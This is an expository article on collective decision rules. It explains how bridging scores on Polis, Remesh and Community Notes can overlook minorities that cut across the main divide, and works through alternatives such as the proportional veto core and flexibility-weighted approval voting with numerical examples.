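# Proportional veto, justified representation and cumulative voting as alternatives to bridging

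## Bridging scores and the minorities they miss

Bridging ranks statements, proposals or posts by a score that is high when an item wins approval in each of several groups that usually disagree. A statement that one camp loves and the other rejects therefore ends up far down the list. By contrast, a plain count of approvals puts first whatever pleases the most people, even if nearly all of them belong to one camp. Online platforms use bridging scores to look for common ground in policy consultations, to pick comments for the top of a page, and to decide which fact-checking notes the public sees.

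The groups usually come from a single split of the participants, the dominant divide, which is often left against right. If a minority has members on both sides of this divide, the other participants can outvote it on each side, and its objection barely affects the score. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has rules that guarantee something to any large enough group, without anyone naming the group in advance. The proportional veto core gives such a group the right to block an outcome, justified representation gives it a claim to one of several places, and cumulative voting lets its members put all their votes on one candidate. Each rule addresses a particular shortcoming of bridging that is easiest to see in the arithmetic.

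### Voters, ballots and committees

The terms come from elections, but the alternatives that voters choose among here are often comments rather than candidates. On an approval ballot, a voter marks each alternative as approved or not approved. On a ranked ballot, the voter orders all the alternatives from best to worst. Ranking takes more work but gives more information, because a voter may prefer one approved alternative to another. Online platforms mostly collect something close to approval ballots, because choosing "agree" or "disagree" takes only a second. A coalition is any set of voters, such as ten people who dislike the same proposal, whether or not they know of each other.

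Some decisions pick a single alternative, such as a mayor or one wording of a policy. Others pick a committee, which is a set of k alternatives, such as the members of a council or the k comments at the top of a page. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) treats comment ranking as picking a committee. A small group can reasonably ask for one of the k places on a committee, but when only one alternative is chosen, the most it can reasonably ask is that the choice not be one it finds unacceptable.

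### Three ways to compute a bridging score

*Bridging Systems* (2023) calls the signal behind most of these methods "diverse approval". An item bridges when people who would normally disagree with its author approve of it. A stronger version requires approval from more than two viewpoints. In practice, the systems differ in where they get their groups and how they combine the groups' approval rates.

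Polis is an online platform where people submit short comments on a policy question and vote on each other's. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026), describe its procedure. Polis fills in the votes that people did not cast, projects the voters onto a plane so that people who vote alike land close together, and runs a standard clustering algorithm to sort them into groups. If $a_g(x)$ is the share of group $g$ that approves comment $x$, and there are $r$ groups, the score is the product

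$$a_1(x) \cdot a_2(x) \cdots a_r(x).$$

On Remesh, a platform for large online dialogues, the organisers typically fix the groups beforehand. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used it with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. There the score is the minimum,

$$\min\{a_1(x), a_2(x), \dots, a_r(x)\},$$

so a statement is only as good as its approval in the group that likes it least.

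*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the minimum closely tracks the product on Polis data. The two formulas diverge when the groups differ in size, because the minimum rewards equal approval rates while the product rewards equal numbers of approvers. Blair and colleagues give the example of a statement with 60 approvers across groups of 70 and 30 people. The minimum is highest when 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller approve, a rate of 0.6 in each. The product is then 0.36, but it rises to about 0.43 (30/70 × 1) when 30 people from each group approve.

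Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X, has no explicit groups in its basic formula. Contributors write notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate them. X tells users that a note appears publicly "if enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful. The points of view come out of a statistical model of the ratings:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

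Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the rating the model predicts rater $u$ will give note $n$, with 1 for "Helpful", 0.5 for "Somewhat Helpful" and 0 for "Not Helpful". The constant $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, and $i_u$ is how generous the rater tends to be. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis that the model learns from the ratings alone, and their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero. The note intercept $i_n$ measures how helpful raters find the note beyond what their positions on the axis predict.

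If only raters on one side like a note, the model can explain the ratings by moving $f_n$ to that side, and $i_n$ stays low. If raters on both sides like it, no position on the axis accounts for the pattern, so $i_n$ has to rise. The fitting procedure also penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large positions (0.15 against 0.03), which favours explaining approval by viewpoint where possible. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes this as separating ideology from note quality. The model is given no labels for left and right, though, and the sign of the axis is arbitrary, because flipping it for both raters and notes leaves every prediction unchanged.

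In the core model, a note counts as helpful when $i_n$ is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). The production system now also uses models for particular topics and groups of users, requires the note's position to lie within 0.5 of the neutral point, and applies several filters to raters and ratings (Andreou and Sirivianos, *Two Fault Lines*, 2026). Every one of these models still represents a viewpoint as a single number. X's documentation describes this as a precaution against overfitting and says X expects to add more dimensions as the data grow.

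### One hundred people and a minority of ten

Suppose 100 people are split into two clusters of 50, the two sides of the dominant divide. A minority M of ten people has five members in each cluster. Everyone votes on three statements, x, y and z. The 90 people outside M approve x, and all of M rejects it. M approves y, and so do 70 others, 35 in each cluster. Only M approves z.

| Statement | Approvers in each cluster | Approval rate in each cluster | Minimum | Product |
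|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 45 of 50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| y | 40 of 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| z | 5 of 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first failure is that statement x wins under both formulas and M cannot stop it, even though every member of M and a large majority of each cluster accept the available alternative, y.

Choosing x is a failure by the standard that motivates bridging, though not by ordinary majority standards, since 10 people reject x and 20 reject y. Someone who thinks approvals should simply be added up would accept x, but would also have no use for bridging. A bridging score is meant to prevent a large number of approvals on one side from overriding the other side. M gets no such protection, only because its disagreement with everyone else doesn't follow the dominant divide.

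The second failure is that M cannot get its own statement, z, shown. Suppose the platform has ten places at the top of the page. M is a tenth of the participants, so its proportional share is one place. But if ten statements are about as popular as x or y, they all score far above z and fill all ten places. Revel and colleagues give a smaller example, with six users and three places. Four of the six users approve none of the three comments with the highest diverse approval, even though those four form two pairs, each of which is a third of the audience and agrees on a comment of its own.

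These problems are separate, because letting M block x would not put z on the page, and adding z would not remove x.

Data from Community Notes offer some evidence on disagreement that runs across the dominant divide. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings, placing each rater and note on two axes instead of one. In a held-out test on a slightly later release of the data, adding the second axis reduced the typical prediction error from 0.3085 to 0.2899, while adding a third reduced it only to 0.2892. They interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters on the first axis, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the neutral point of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it.

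Like z, the notes in that last group draw their support from one end of a divide that the production model has no coordinate for. But these notes have low intercepts in both fits, so a model with two axes and the same publication rule would not publish them either. Some may be less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether they ought to appear. Trust in institutions also varies gradually across the whole population of raters, rather than setting apart a compact tenth of it.

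### Counting the minority as a group

The obvious remedy is to make M a third group of ten, which shrinks the two clusters to 45 people each. Statement x then has approval rates of 1, 1 and 0, so it scores zero under both the product and the minimum. Statement y has rates of about 0.78, 0.78 and 1, so it wins with a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.78.

Once M is recognised as a group, it goes from having no power over x to having a full veto. Neither formula includes group size, so a recognised group of three people, or even one, could also block x. Whether M is recognised depends on a clustering algorithm or on the organisers' list of groups.

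Polis softens this a little. In the version that Blair and colleagues reproduce, a group's approval rate is its number of approvals plus one, divided by its number of votes plus two, a common correction for small samples. M's approval rate for x is then 1/12 instead of zero. Statement x scores about 0.08 and y about 0.54, so the veto still works. An objector in a group of one would contribute a factor of 1/3, which is a much weaker veto. That difference is a side effect of the correction and isn't based on any principle about how much a group of a given size should be able to block.

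Konya and colleagues encountered the full veto in practice. When statements are scored by their minimum agreement across many demographic segments (by age, gender, religiosity and so on), a statement that bridges the critical divide can be excluded because one subgroup's agreement looks low. On Remesh that low figure may even be wrong, because each participant votes on only some of the statements and an algorithm infers the rest. Konya and colleagues therefore built a second list with the Community Notes model and kept every statement that made either list. This saves good statements from an accidental veto, but it also means that a small group's genuine objection is no longer enough to keep a statement out.

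Recognizing the minority as a third cluster does not help z. Its approval rates become 0, 0 and 1, and its score falls from 0.01 to zero, because each of the two large clusters also has a veto and nobody in either of them approves z.

### Averaging over every split

Blair and colleagues trace the trouble to the reliance on a single partition, and they propose to use many. Every statement $y$ already splits the participants in two, into those who approve it and those who don't. A statement $x$ that does well in both halves bridges that particular split. The overall score of $x$ is its average over the splits that all the statements in a set $C$ induce:

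$$B(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y \in C} b\left(a_{x|y},\, a_{x|\bar y};\, w_y\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of statements in $C$, $a_{x|y}$ and $a_{x|\bar y}$ are the approval rates of $x$ among participants who approve $y$ and those who disapprove of it, and $w_y$ is the share of participants who approve $y$. The function $b$ combines the two rates into a score for one split, for example by taking their minimum or product.

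Blair and colleagues prove that averaged scores of this form are the only ones that satisfy three conditions. The score must not depend on voters' identities. It must not change when every voter is copied the same number of times. And when two sets of statements are pooled, the score of $x$ must be the average of its scores on each set, weighted by the number of statements in each. The first two conditions are hard to object to. The third is mainly responsible for the averaging, and it is the one that matters for M.

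Suppose x and y from the 100-person example are scored with the minimum against ten other statements. Nine of these split the participants 50 to 50 along the dominant divide, and the tenth separates the ten members of M from the other 90 people. Statement x gets 0.9 on each of the nine and zero on the tenth, because nobody in M approves it, for an average of 0.81. Statement y gets 0.8 on each of the nine and about 0.78 on the tenth, because 70 of the 90 people outside M approve it, for an average of about 0.80. So x still wins, narrowly.

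If two of the ten statements isolate M, the score of x drops to 0.72, while y stays at about 0.80 and wins. y overtakes x once roughly 11% of the statements isolate M. M's influence now grows gradually, which is an improvement on the jump from no veto to a full one. But it grows with the number of statements that happen to isolate M and depends little on M's size.

The example also favors M, because real statements rarely isolate a group exactly. Suppose M and ten outsiders approve each splitting statement that concerns M. Half of those approvers like x, so x scores 0.5 on these splits instead of zero. Three in ten splitting statements, rather than two, must then concern M for y to overtake x.

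The choice of $b$ matters too. Blair and colleagues recommend replacing the Polis product with a function they call pairwise disagreement, $4w(1-w)\,a_1 a_2$, where $w$ and $1-w$ are the relative sizes of the two halves. It has an attractive interpretation as the total number of disagreements, across all the statements, between pairs of people who approve x. The factor $4w(1-w)$ equals 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a split of 10 against 90. In the example with exact splits, four of the ten statements therefore have to isolate M before y overtakes x. A small minority fares considerably worse under pairwise disagreement than under the averaged minimum.

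Since each statement counts once, participants can also change the scores by posting. M, or anyone sympathetic to it, could add a few statements that separate M from the rest. Other participants could dilute M's influence, even without meaning to, by adding more statements about left and right. A minority whose concern nobody has written about has no protection. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the statements to be a meaningful proxy for the opinion splits in the population. They expect contentious issues to attract more comments and moderators to remove irrelevant ones, and they suggest giving platitudes and off-topic comments less weight. None of this makes the number of splits that isolate a group depend on the group's size.

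### Tests on French elections and a Polis conversation

Blair and colleagues compared pairwise disagreement and the averaged minimum with their reproduction of the Polis score. They first used approval ballots that researchers collected during the French presidential elections of 2002 (2,597 voters, 16 candidates) and 2007 (2,836 voters, 12 candidates). They judged each candidate by overall approval and by how much the candidate's approvers differed from one another in their other votes.

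In 2002 the methods made different but defensible choices. The averaged minimum and the Polis score both put Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, with 30% approval from a varied set of voters, while pairwise disagreement put Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval from a somewhat more uniform set. In 2007 the averaged minimum and pairwise disagreement both chose the centrist François Bayrou, the most obvious bridging candidate, whom 47% of voters approved. The Polis score wrongly ranked him 11th of 12 because of the clusters its algorithm happened to find, and it put Arlette Laguiller first, although she had lower approval and less varied approvers.

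That is good evidence against relying on one partition. We can infer much less from it about minorities like M, because overall approval and the average difference between approvers both change only slightly when a tenth of the voters object to a candidate. Blair and colleagues did not test how small groups that cut across the main divide fare under any of the measures.

They also removed votes at random from the French data and checked how well each method recovered its own full ranking. The new measures' rankings stayed close to the full ones, but the Polis score deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half of the votes remained. When the removal imitated the way Polis chooses which comments to show each person, the Polis ranking at low observation rates was negatively correlated with the one from complete data. Real conversations often have far fewer than half of the possible votes; the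 median share was 15.5% in the public Polis datasets that Blair and colleagues looked at. These tests clustered the voters once, at the end, whereas the live platform updates its clusters as people vote.

The last test used a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 participants, 54 comments and 15.7% of the possible votes. The top comment by Polis score was a worry that customers would face higher prices and go out less, which had 59% approval. The top comment by averaged minimum was that no business should pay less than a livable wage, which had 63% approval and more varied approvers. The top comment by pairwise disagreement was the mildest of the three, that something must be done about income inequality and this was "a good if imperfect start", which had 72% approval. Blair and colleagues treat the test as descriptive because the missing votes depend on what Polis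 showed people and what they chose to skip, and there is no complete ranking to check the results against.

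## The proportional veto core

Under a bridging score, M has a full veto over x if the platform counts M as a group, and almost no influence if it doesn't. The economist Hervé Moulin studied a rule under which a coalition's power to block depends only on its size, first in *The Proportional Veto Principle* (1981) and then in *Voting with Proportional Veto Power* (1982). Every coalition has this power at once, even though coalitions overlap and want different things. The question is how much power each can have before they together block every option.

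Suppose 100 people choose one of 20 alternatives, and any five of them may strike out an alternative that all five rank last. If the 100 people fall into 20 groups of five, and each group ranks a different alternative last, they can strike out all 20. If it takes six people instead, at least one alternative remains, because striking out all 20 would take 120 people.

Moulin's rule extends this limit to coalitions of every size. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, restate his two main results. The first is that at least one alternative always survives the rule. The second is that every alternative that survives it also survives any other rule that assigns blocking power by size alone and always leaves at least one alternative. Kirneva and Núñez (2021), in *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, summarise this as the smallest set of outcomes among stable rules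 that treat voters alike.

### What a coalition can block

Take $n$ voters who each rank $m$ alternatives. A coalition $T$ blocks an alternative $a$ if there is a set $B$ of alternatives such that every member of $T$ prefers everything in $B$ to $a$, and

$$\frac{|B|}{m} > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n},$$

where $|B|$ and $|T|$ are the sizes of the two sets. The proportional veto core is the set of alternatives that no coalition blocks. For example, a coalition of 30% of the voters blocks $a$ if more than 70% of the alternatives are ones that every member prefers to $a$.

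The inequality comes from supposing that $T$ can veto a share of the alternatives just below its own share of the voters. If $B$ is large enough, $T$ can veto every alternative outside $B$, so the winner must come from $B$. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) explains that choosing $a$ is therefore unstable, because every member of $T$ would do better if the coalition used its vetoes this way.

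The same condition can be written as a count. The number of alternatives that $T$ can strike out is

$$v(T) = \left\lceil \frac{m|T|}{n} \right\rceil - 1,$$

the largest whole number strictly below the coalition's proportional share of the alternatives. $T$ blocks $a$ when at most $v(T)$ alternatives lie outside $B$. Since $a$ itself always lies outside $B$, a coalition with $v(T) = 1$ can block only an alternative that all its members rank last, and a coalition with $v(T) = 0$ can't block anything.

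| Members, out of 100 voters | Can block, of 10 alternatives | Can block, of 20 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 | 9 |
| 51 | 5 | 10 |
| 90 | 8 | 17 |
| 100 | 9 | 19 |

The word "strictly" matters when a coalition's share is a whole number. Ten people who make up exactly a tenth of the voters can't block one of ten alternatives, because otherwise ten such groups could together block all ten. In the bottom row, the whole electorate can block all but one alternative, so if everyone prefers b to a, a is never in the core.

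### Voting by veto, and why something always survives

Voting by striking out alternatives is slightly older than Moulin's papers. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller proposed a way for a group to choose a public good without treating any individual unfairly. Each voter makes one proposal, and the status quo is added, so there is one more alternative than voters. The voters then take turns striking the alternative they like least among those that remain. The alternative left at the end is not any voter's last choice.

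Ianovski and Kondratev give an example with four voters and five alternatives, relabelled here as p, q, r, s and u.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Strikes, in the order 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u, q, r, s, p | p |
| 2 | q, u, r, s, p | s |
| 3 | s, q, u, r, p | r |
| 4 | p, r, s, u, q | q |

Alternative u survives, and no coalition can block it. Suppose that $k$ of the voters did block u, using a set $B$ of alternatives they all prefer to u. Each of them struck a different alternative while u was still on the list, so each struck one they liked less than u. None of those $k$ alternatives can be in $B$, and neither can u, which leaves at most $n-k$ of the $n+1$ alternatives. But $k$ voters can strike out only $k$ alternatives in an election of this size, so $B$ would need at least $n+1-k$ members, one more than it can have. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground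 in a Sea of Alternatives*, use the same argument in a proof about much larger sets of statements.

Mueller's procedure works only when there is exactly one more alternative than voters. Moulin removed this restriction by splitting vetoes and alternatives into smaller pieces, in a procedure called voting by veto tokens. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, describe a version called Serial Veto that makes the counting easy. With $n$ voters and $m$ alternatives, each voter has $m$ strikes, and an alternative disappears after $n$ strikes. Voters take turns using one strike on the remaining alternative they like least. There are just enough strikes to remove every alternative, and the last one to disappear wins.

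The proof carries over. Suppose $a$ wins but $T$ blocks it with the set $B$. Because $a$ stayed on the list until the final strike, every member of $T$ always had something no better than $a$ to strike, and never touched $B$. All of the coalition's $m|T|$ strikes therefore landed on the $m-|B|$ alternatives outside $B$, which can absorb only $n(m-|B|)$ strikes. But multiplying out the blocking condition gives

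$$n(m-|B|) < m|T|,$$

so the coalition had more strikes than those alternatives could absorb, which is impossible. Since the procedure always produces a winner, the core always contains at least one alternative.

The order of the turns can change which alternative wins. Suppose voter 1 ranks p, q, r and voter 2 ranks q, p, r, and each has one strike. If voter 1 goes first, she strikes r, voter 2 then strikes p, and q wins. If voter 2 goes first, p wins. Whoever goes first wastes her strike on r, which the other voter would have struck anyway. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) reports that an alternative is in the core exactly when voting by veto tokens can elect it, so both p and q are in the core.

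### Simultaneous veto

A public decision shouldn't depend on who goes first. Drawing the order at random would be fair, but the result would depend on luck. Ianovski and Kondratev instead let everyone strike at the same time and at the same speed. They call the rule veto by consumption, and Micha and Kizilkaya call it Simultaneous Veto.

Suppose one voter working alone needs an hour to remove an alternative. In the example with four voters, voters 1, 2 and 3 start on p and remove it in 20 minutes, while voter 4 works on q. Voters 1 and 2 then move to s and voter 3 to r. At 50 minutes, voters 1 and 2 finish removing s and join voter 3 on r, which is half removed. At 60 minutes, r and q are both removed. All four voters then turn to u, the only alternative left, which lasts until minute 75 and wins.

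The proof above also shows that the winner is in the core, with time in place of strikes. If a coalition blocked the winner, its members would work only on alternatives outside $B$ while the winner remained, and they would finish all of these, including the supposed winner, before the end.

The core can be large, so a platform needs some rule for choosing within it. Ianovski and Kondratev simulated elections in which every ranking is equally likely. With 100 voters and 10 alternatives, the core contained 58% of the alternatives on average. With 100 voters and 100 alternatives it contained 73%, but adding one more alternative cut this to 37%, because each individual voter can then block something. In similar simulations with 100 voters, simultaneous veto nearly always produced a single winner. People in a real population agree about a good deal, so random rankings model them poorly and the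 exact percentages don't mean much. A platform could also compute the core first and then use another rule, even a bridging score, to choose from it.

### Computing the core

Applying the definition directly requires checking every coalition, and 100 voters form about $10^{30}$ of them. This was a serious objection to the core until Ianovski and Kondratev found a test whose running time is polynomial in the numbers of voters and alternatives.

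To test an alternative $a$, put the voters on one side of a diagram and the other alternatives on the opposite side. Draw a line from a voter to every alternative that the voter prefers to $a$. A coalition and its set $B$ then form a biclique, meaning a set of voters and a set of alternatives in which every voter has a line to every alternative. Give each voter a weight of $m$ and each alternative a weight of $n$, as Chooi and colleagues do. The blocking condition becomes

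$$m|T| + n|B| > nm,$$

so $a$ is outside the core exactly when the heaviest biclique weighs more than $nm$. In a two-sided diagram like this, finding the heaviest biclique reduces to finding a minimum cut in a network, or equivalently a maximum flow. Both are standard problems with fast algorithms.

The flow version amounts to giving each voter $m$ strikes, which they may use only on alternatives they like less than $a$. Each of the other $m-1$ alternatives is eliminated after $n$ strikes. If the voters can distribute their strikes so that all of these are eliminated, then $a$ is in the core. Otherwise, some coalition blocks it. Ianovski and Kondratev show that computing the whole core takes at most a constant multiple of $m \max(n^3, m^3)$ steps. With 100 voters and 20 alternatives, that is on the order of 20 million steps, which is trivial for a computer.

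### One hundred people and 20 alternatives

Suppose again that the minority M has ten people, five in each cluster, but that everyone now ranks 20 alternatives. The 90 people outside M share one ranking, with x first, y second and an alternative w third. These rankings fit the earlier approval ballots if 70 of the 90 approve both x and y and the other 20 approve only x. Everyone in M ranks x last.

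M can block exactly one alternative, and since all its members rank x last, it blocks x. Six of its ten members would have been enough. Counting strikes gives the same result. Removing the other 19 alternatives would take 1,900 strikes, 100 for each. The 90 people who like x have only 1,800, and M's 200 can't be used on the other alternatives, because no member of M ranks any of them below x.

The 90 can block 17 alternatives, which is everything below w in their ranking. So they lose their first choice but are sure of getting their second or third. Which one they get depends on M. If at least six members of M prefer y to w, as M's approval of y suggests, they and the 90 can together block w, leaving only y in the core. If fewer than six do, both y and w are in the core. Simultaneous veto then still picks y, unless all members of M rank y so low that they veto only y from the moment x is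 eliminated until the end. In that case, y and w tie.

This outcome fixes the failure in which x beat y under both bridging formulas. The 90 still block z, the statement that only M approves, because they rank it well below w.

With 10 alternatives, M can block nothing. Removing everything except x now takes 900 strikes, exactly as many as the 90 supporters of x have. But the 90 can block only eight alternatives, so y also survives and x isn't certain to win. Under simultaneous veto, x and y tie. With nine alternatives, the 90 can force x, and with 11, M can block x. M's power thus depends on how many alternatives are on the list, even when nobody takes the extra ones seriously, so people could manipulate the vote by padding the list with copies.

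### Majority rule, individual vetoes and bridging

Ianovski and Kondratev open with an example that shows how the core differs from majority rule. Sixty people rank p, q, r, and forty rank q, r, p. A majority puts p first, but the forty can block one of the three alternatives, and they block p. The sixty block r, so only q remains in the core.

Whether q is the better choice depends on what the group is choosing. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that if p and q are candidates for president, 60% of the public would constantly oppose q's initiatives. If they are meeting times, q lets most people attend while p leaves the hall half empty. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, p is unlikely to stop the violence. The core suits decisions that fail when a sizeable group finds the result intolerable. It also makes it hard for a bloc to impose its first choice. With 20 alternatives, the bloc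 needs more than 95% of the voters to be sure of getting it.

An individual can block an alternative alone only when there are more alternatives than voters. In a group of 100 choosing among 20 alternatives, each person holds slightly less than a fifth of a veto, which has no effect until enough people agree. In Ianovski and Kondratev's example with four voters and five alternatives, each voter can block their last choice, which leaves only u in the core. They then add a fifth voter, who ranks r first and u last. Now nobody can block anything alone, and q, r, s and u are all in the core.

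The main difference from bridging is that nobody has to identify the groups. Chooi and colleagues point out that the core gives a guarantee to every subset of the voters, not only to the groups that Polis or Remesh works with. M has the same power whether its members all sit in one cluster or are spread over both, and that power grows with M's size. Three people out of 100, who could block a statement under bridging if they were a recognised cluster, can block an alternative here only if there are at least 34 alternatives.

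The core also rules out some divisive statements, as bridging does. If the dominant divide splits the voters into two camps of 50, and each camp agrees on its ranking, each can block its bottom nine of 20 alternatives. This excludes any statement that one camp loves and the other ranks in its bottom nine. But a statement that the second camp ranks 11th can still be in the core, even if nobody in that camp would approve it and its bridging score would be zero, because rankings don't record which alternatives voters approve. If M finds all 20 alternatives unacceptable, it can still block only one of them.

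### When the minority disagrees about the alternatives

The example relies heavily on the assumption that all ten members of M rank x last. They could still have ten different first choices and rank the alternatives above x in any order. The result depends on whether they agree about which alternatives, if any, are worse than x.

Micha and Kizilkaya's version of the definition makes this easy to count. Let $N_a(T)$ be the set containing $a$ and every alternative that at least one member of $T$ ranks below $a$. Then $T$ blocks $a$ exactly when

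$$\frac{|N_a(T)|}{m} < \frac{|T|}{n}.$$

With 100 voters and 20 alternatives, a coalition needs more than five times as many members as there are alternatives in this set. If x is everyone's last choice, the set contains only x, and six people are enough. If all of M ranks one other alternative below x, the set contains two alternatives and 11 people are needed, so M just fails. Each further alternative that even one member ranks below x adds five to the number required.

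Suppose five members of M rank y last, the other five rank w last, and all ten rank x 19th out of 20. The set now contains x, y and w, and blocking x would take 16 people. Under simultaneous veto, x wins despite its low rank in M, because the ten members spend nearly all their time vetoing y and w and hardly any vetoing x.

It's hard to say what M has lost, even though that sounds like a failure of the rule. The other 90 people can block everything except x, y and w, so only y or w could have replaced x. Each of these is worse than x for half of M. The ten people all have a low opinion of x, but they have no shared interest in replacing it with y or w.

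M has a better complaint when its members disagree about alternatives that have no chance of winning. Suppose each of the ten ranks a different alternative last, these ten alternatives are also the bottom ten for everyone else, and x is again second from last for all of M. M loses its formal right to block x, because the set $N_x(M)$ has 11 members. But x still loses under simultaneous veto. The other 90 voters quickly remove the unpopular alternatives, and members of M start vetoing x once their last choices are gone. On the timescale used above, the procedure lasts 12 minutes, and x is eliminated after about nine and a half. If M ranks y near the top, y wins. M gets the outcome it wanted, but only because of the procedure, since x is in the core and another rule that selects from the core could choose it.

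Fixing this by requiring only that each coalition member prefer enough alternatives to $a$, rather than that all members prefer the same set, can leave every alternative blocked. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example with two voters and three alternatives. One voter ranks p, q, r and the other ranks r, q, p. Under either rule, the first voter can block r and the second can block p. The looser rule also lets them block q together, because each prefers another alternative to it.

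## Veto rights with approval votes and open-ended sets of statements

The proportional veto core requires full rankings and a fixed list of alternatives. Online platforms often have neither, because participants vote only on the comments they see, and a language model can write new comments on request. Researchers have adapted the veto to both situations.

### Why breaking ties fails

An approval ballot is a ranking with many ties, in which everything a voter approves ranks above everything else. If a platform breaks the ties arbitrarily and computes the core from the resulting ranking, the outcome can be very poor. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, by Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, shows this with an example of three voters and four alternatives.

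| Voter | Approves | One possible ranking | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, c | b, c, a, d | d |
| 2 | b, d | b, d, a, c | c |
| 3 | c, d | c, d, a, b | b |

Each of the three voters can block their last choice. Together they block b, c and d, although two voters approve each of these. That leaves only a, which nobody approves.

Nothing in the ballots justifies this. Voter 1 disapproves of both a and d, and only the arbitrary tie-break put d last. If the tie-break puts a last on all three ballots instead, the core consists of b, c and d.

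### Flexible-voter representation

Halpern and colleagues avoid the problem by basing a group's power on how many alternatives its members approve. A voter's flexibility is the share of alternatives they approve, so someone who approves 15 of 20 has a flexibility of 0.75. A voter is $s$-flexible if this share is at least $s$.

Halpern and colleagues define the flexible-voter representation of a voting rule $R$, written $\mathrm{FVR}(R,s)$, as the smallest fraction $r$ such that every group of s-flexible voters containing more than a fraction $r$ of the electorate has at least one member who approves the winner. Such a group can therefore veto any alternative that all its members disapprove of. A lower number means a stronger veto right.

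Suppose every voter approves a share $s$ of the alternatives, and the approvals are spread evenly across them. Then about a share $1-s$ of the voters disapproves of each alternative, so no rule can guarantee that a smaller share disapproves of the winner.

The bound resembles the blocking condition for rankings, with $s$ in place of the share of alternatives that all the coalition's members prefer. But here the members don't have to approve the same alternatives.

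That helps with the earlier case in which everyone in M ranked x 19th of 20 but they disagreed about which alternative was worst. Because of that disagreement, blocking x would have taken 16 people. With approval ballots, 11 people are enough if each disapproves x and one other alternative, no matter which other alternative each person chooses.

### A scoring rule that reaches the bound

Plain approval voting, which picks the alternative with the most approvals, has an FVR of $1/(1+s)$. Suppose a group makes up a share $r$ of the electorate and each member approves a share $s$ of the alternatives. Some alternative must then have approvals from at least a share $rs$ of the electorate. An alternative that the whole group disapproves can have approvals from at most a share $1-r$. The group is sure to block such an alternative only if $rs > 1-r$, which means $r > 1/(1+s)$.

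| Share of alternatives each member approves | Group must exceed, under the best possible rule | Group must exceed, under approval voting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% |
| 95% | 5% | 51% |

Approval voting never gives this guarantee to a group smaller than a majority, no matter how accommodating its members are.

One remedy is to count only the voters who are s-flexible for some chosen $s$. This reaches the bound at that value, but it throws away the ballot of anyone who falls just short. Weighting each approval by the voter's flexibility reaches the bound only at $s = 1/2$, and weighting by its square only at $s = 2/3$. Halpern and colleagues found a weight that reaches it for every $s$ at once. If $f_i$ is the flexibility of voter $i$, each alternative $a$ gets the score

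$$\sum_{i \text{ approves } a} \frac{1}{1-f_i},$$

and the highest score wins. The rule ignores anyone who approves everything, since such a ballot doesn't favour any alternative over another.

A short proof turns the scores into penalties. Each voter gives $1/(1-f_i)$ penalty points to every alternative they disapprove, and the alternative with the fewest points wins. This always gives the same winner as the original scores. A voter disapproves $(1-f_i)m$ of the $m$ alternatives, so each voter gives out exactly $m$ points, and all $n$ voters give out $nm$. The alternatives receive $n$ points on average, so the winner receives at most $n$. Every $s$-flexible voter who disapproves the winner gives it at least $1/(1-s)$ points, so at most $(1-s)n$ such voters disapprove it.

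The argument works because approval voters object equally to every alternative they disapprove of, so each voter can divide a fixed budget among those alternatives. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, apart from rescaling, no other weight of this kind reaches the bound for every $s$.

### What it means to reward flexibility

With 20 alternatives, the minority M is certain to block x only if each member approves all 19 others. Suppose they do, and the other 90 people vote as before, with 70 approving both x and y and 20 approving only x. Each member of M then has a weight of 20, compared with about 1.1 for everyone else. Statement y wins with about 278 points, and x gets about 99.

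This is the result M wanted, but the other scores are less reassuring. Each of the 18 statements that only M approves gets 200 points, twice as many as x. If y were not on the list, the rule would choose a statement that 90 of the 100 people disapprove of. Those 90 could have blocked 17 of the 20 alternatives with rankings, but here they can't block any, because a group whose members approve only one or two of 20 alternatives must make up at least 90% of the electorate to block anything, and more than that to be certain.

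M also has influence before it has a guaranteed veto. If each member approves only 10 alternatives, including y, then x narrowly wins, but with 11 approvals each, y overtakes x.

Whether this is fair depends on why people approve many alternatives. Someone who accepts 19 proposals and rejects one may well find that one intolerable. Halpern and colleagues suggest that rewarding flexibility could help in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money and some vote only to support one project. But they also describe an election in which Party A runs 20 candidates and Party B runs two. If everyone approves their own party's whole list, a Party A voter has a weight of 11 and a Party B voter has a weight of 1.1, so Party A would win with just over 9% of the voters. Halpern and colleagues say it may be better to choose the approval winner in such a case.

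Most Polis participants vote on only a small part of the comments, so their measured flexibility would also depend on which comments the platform showed them.

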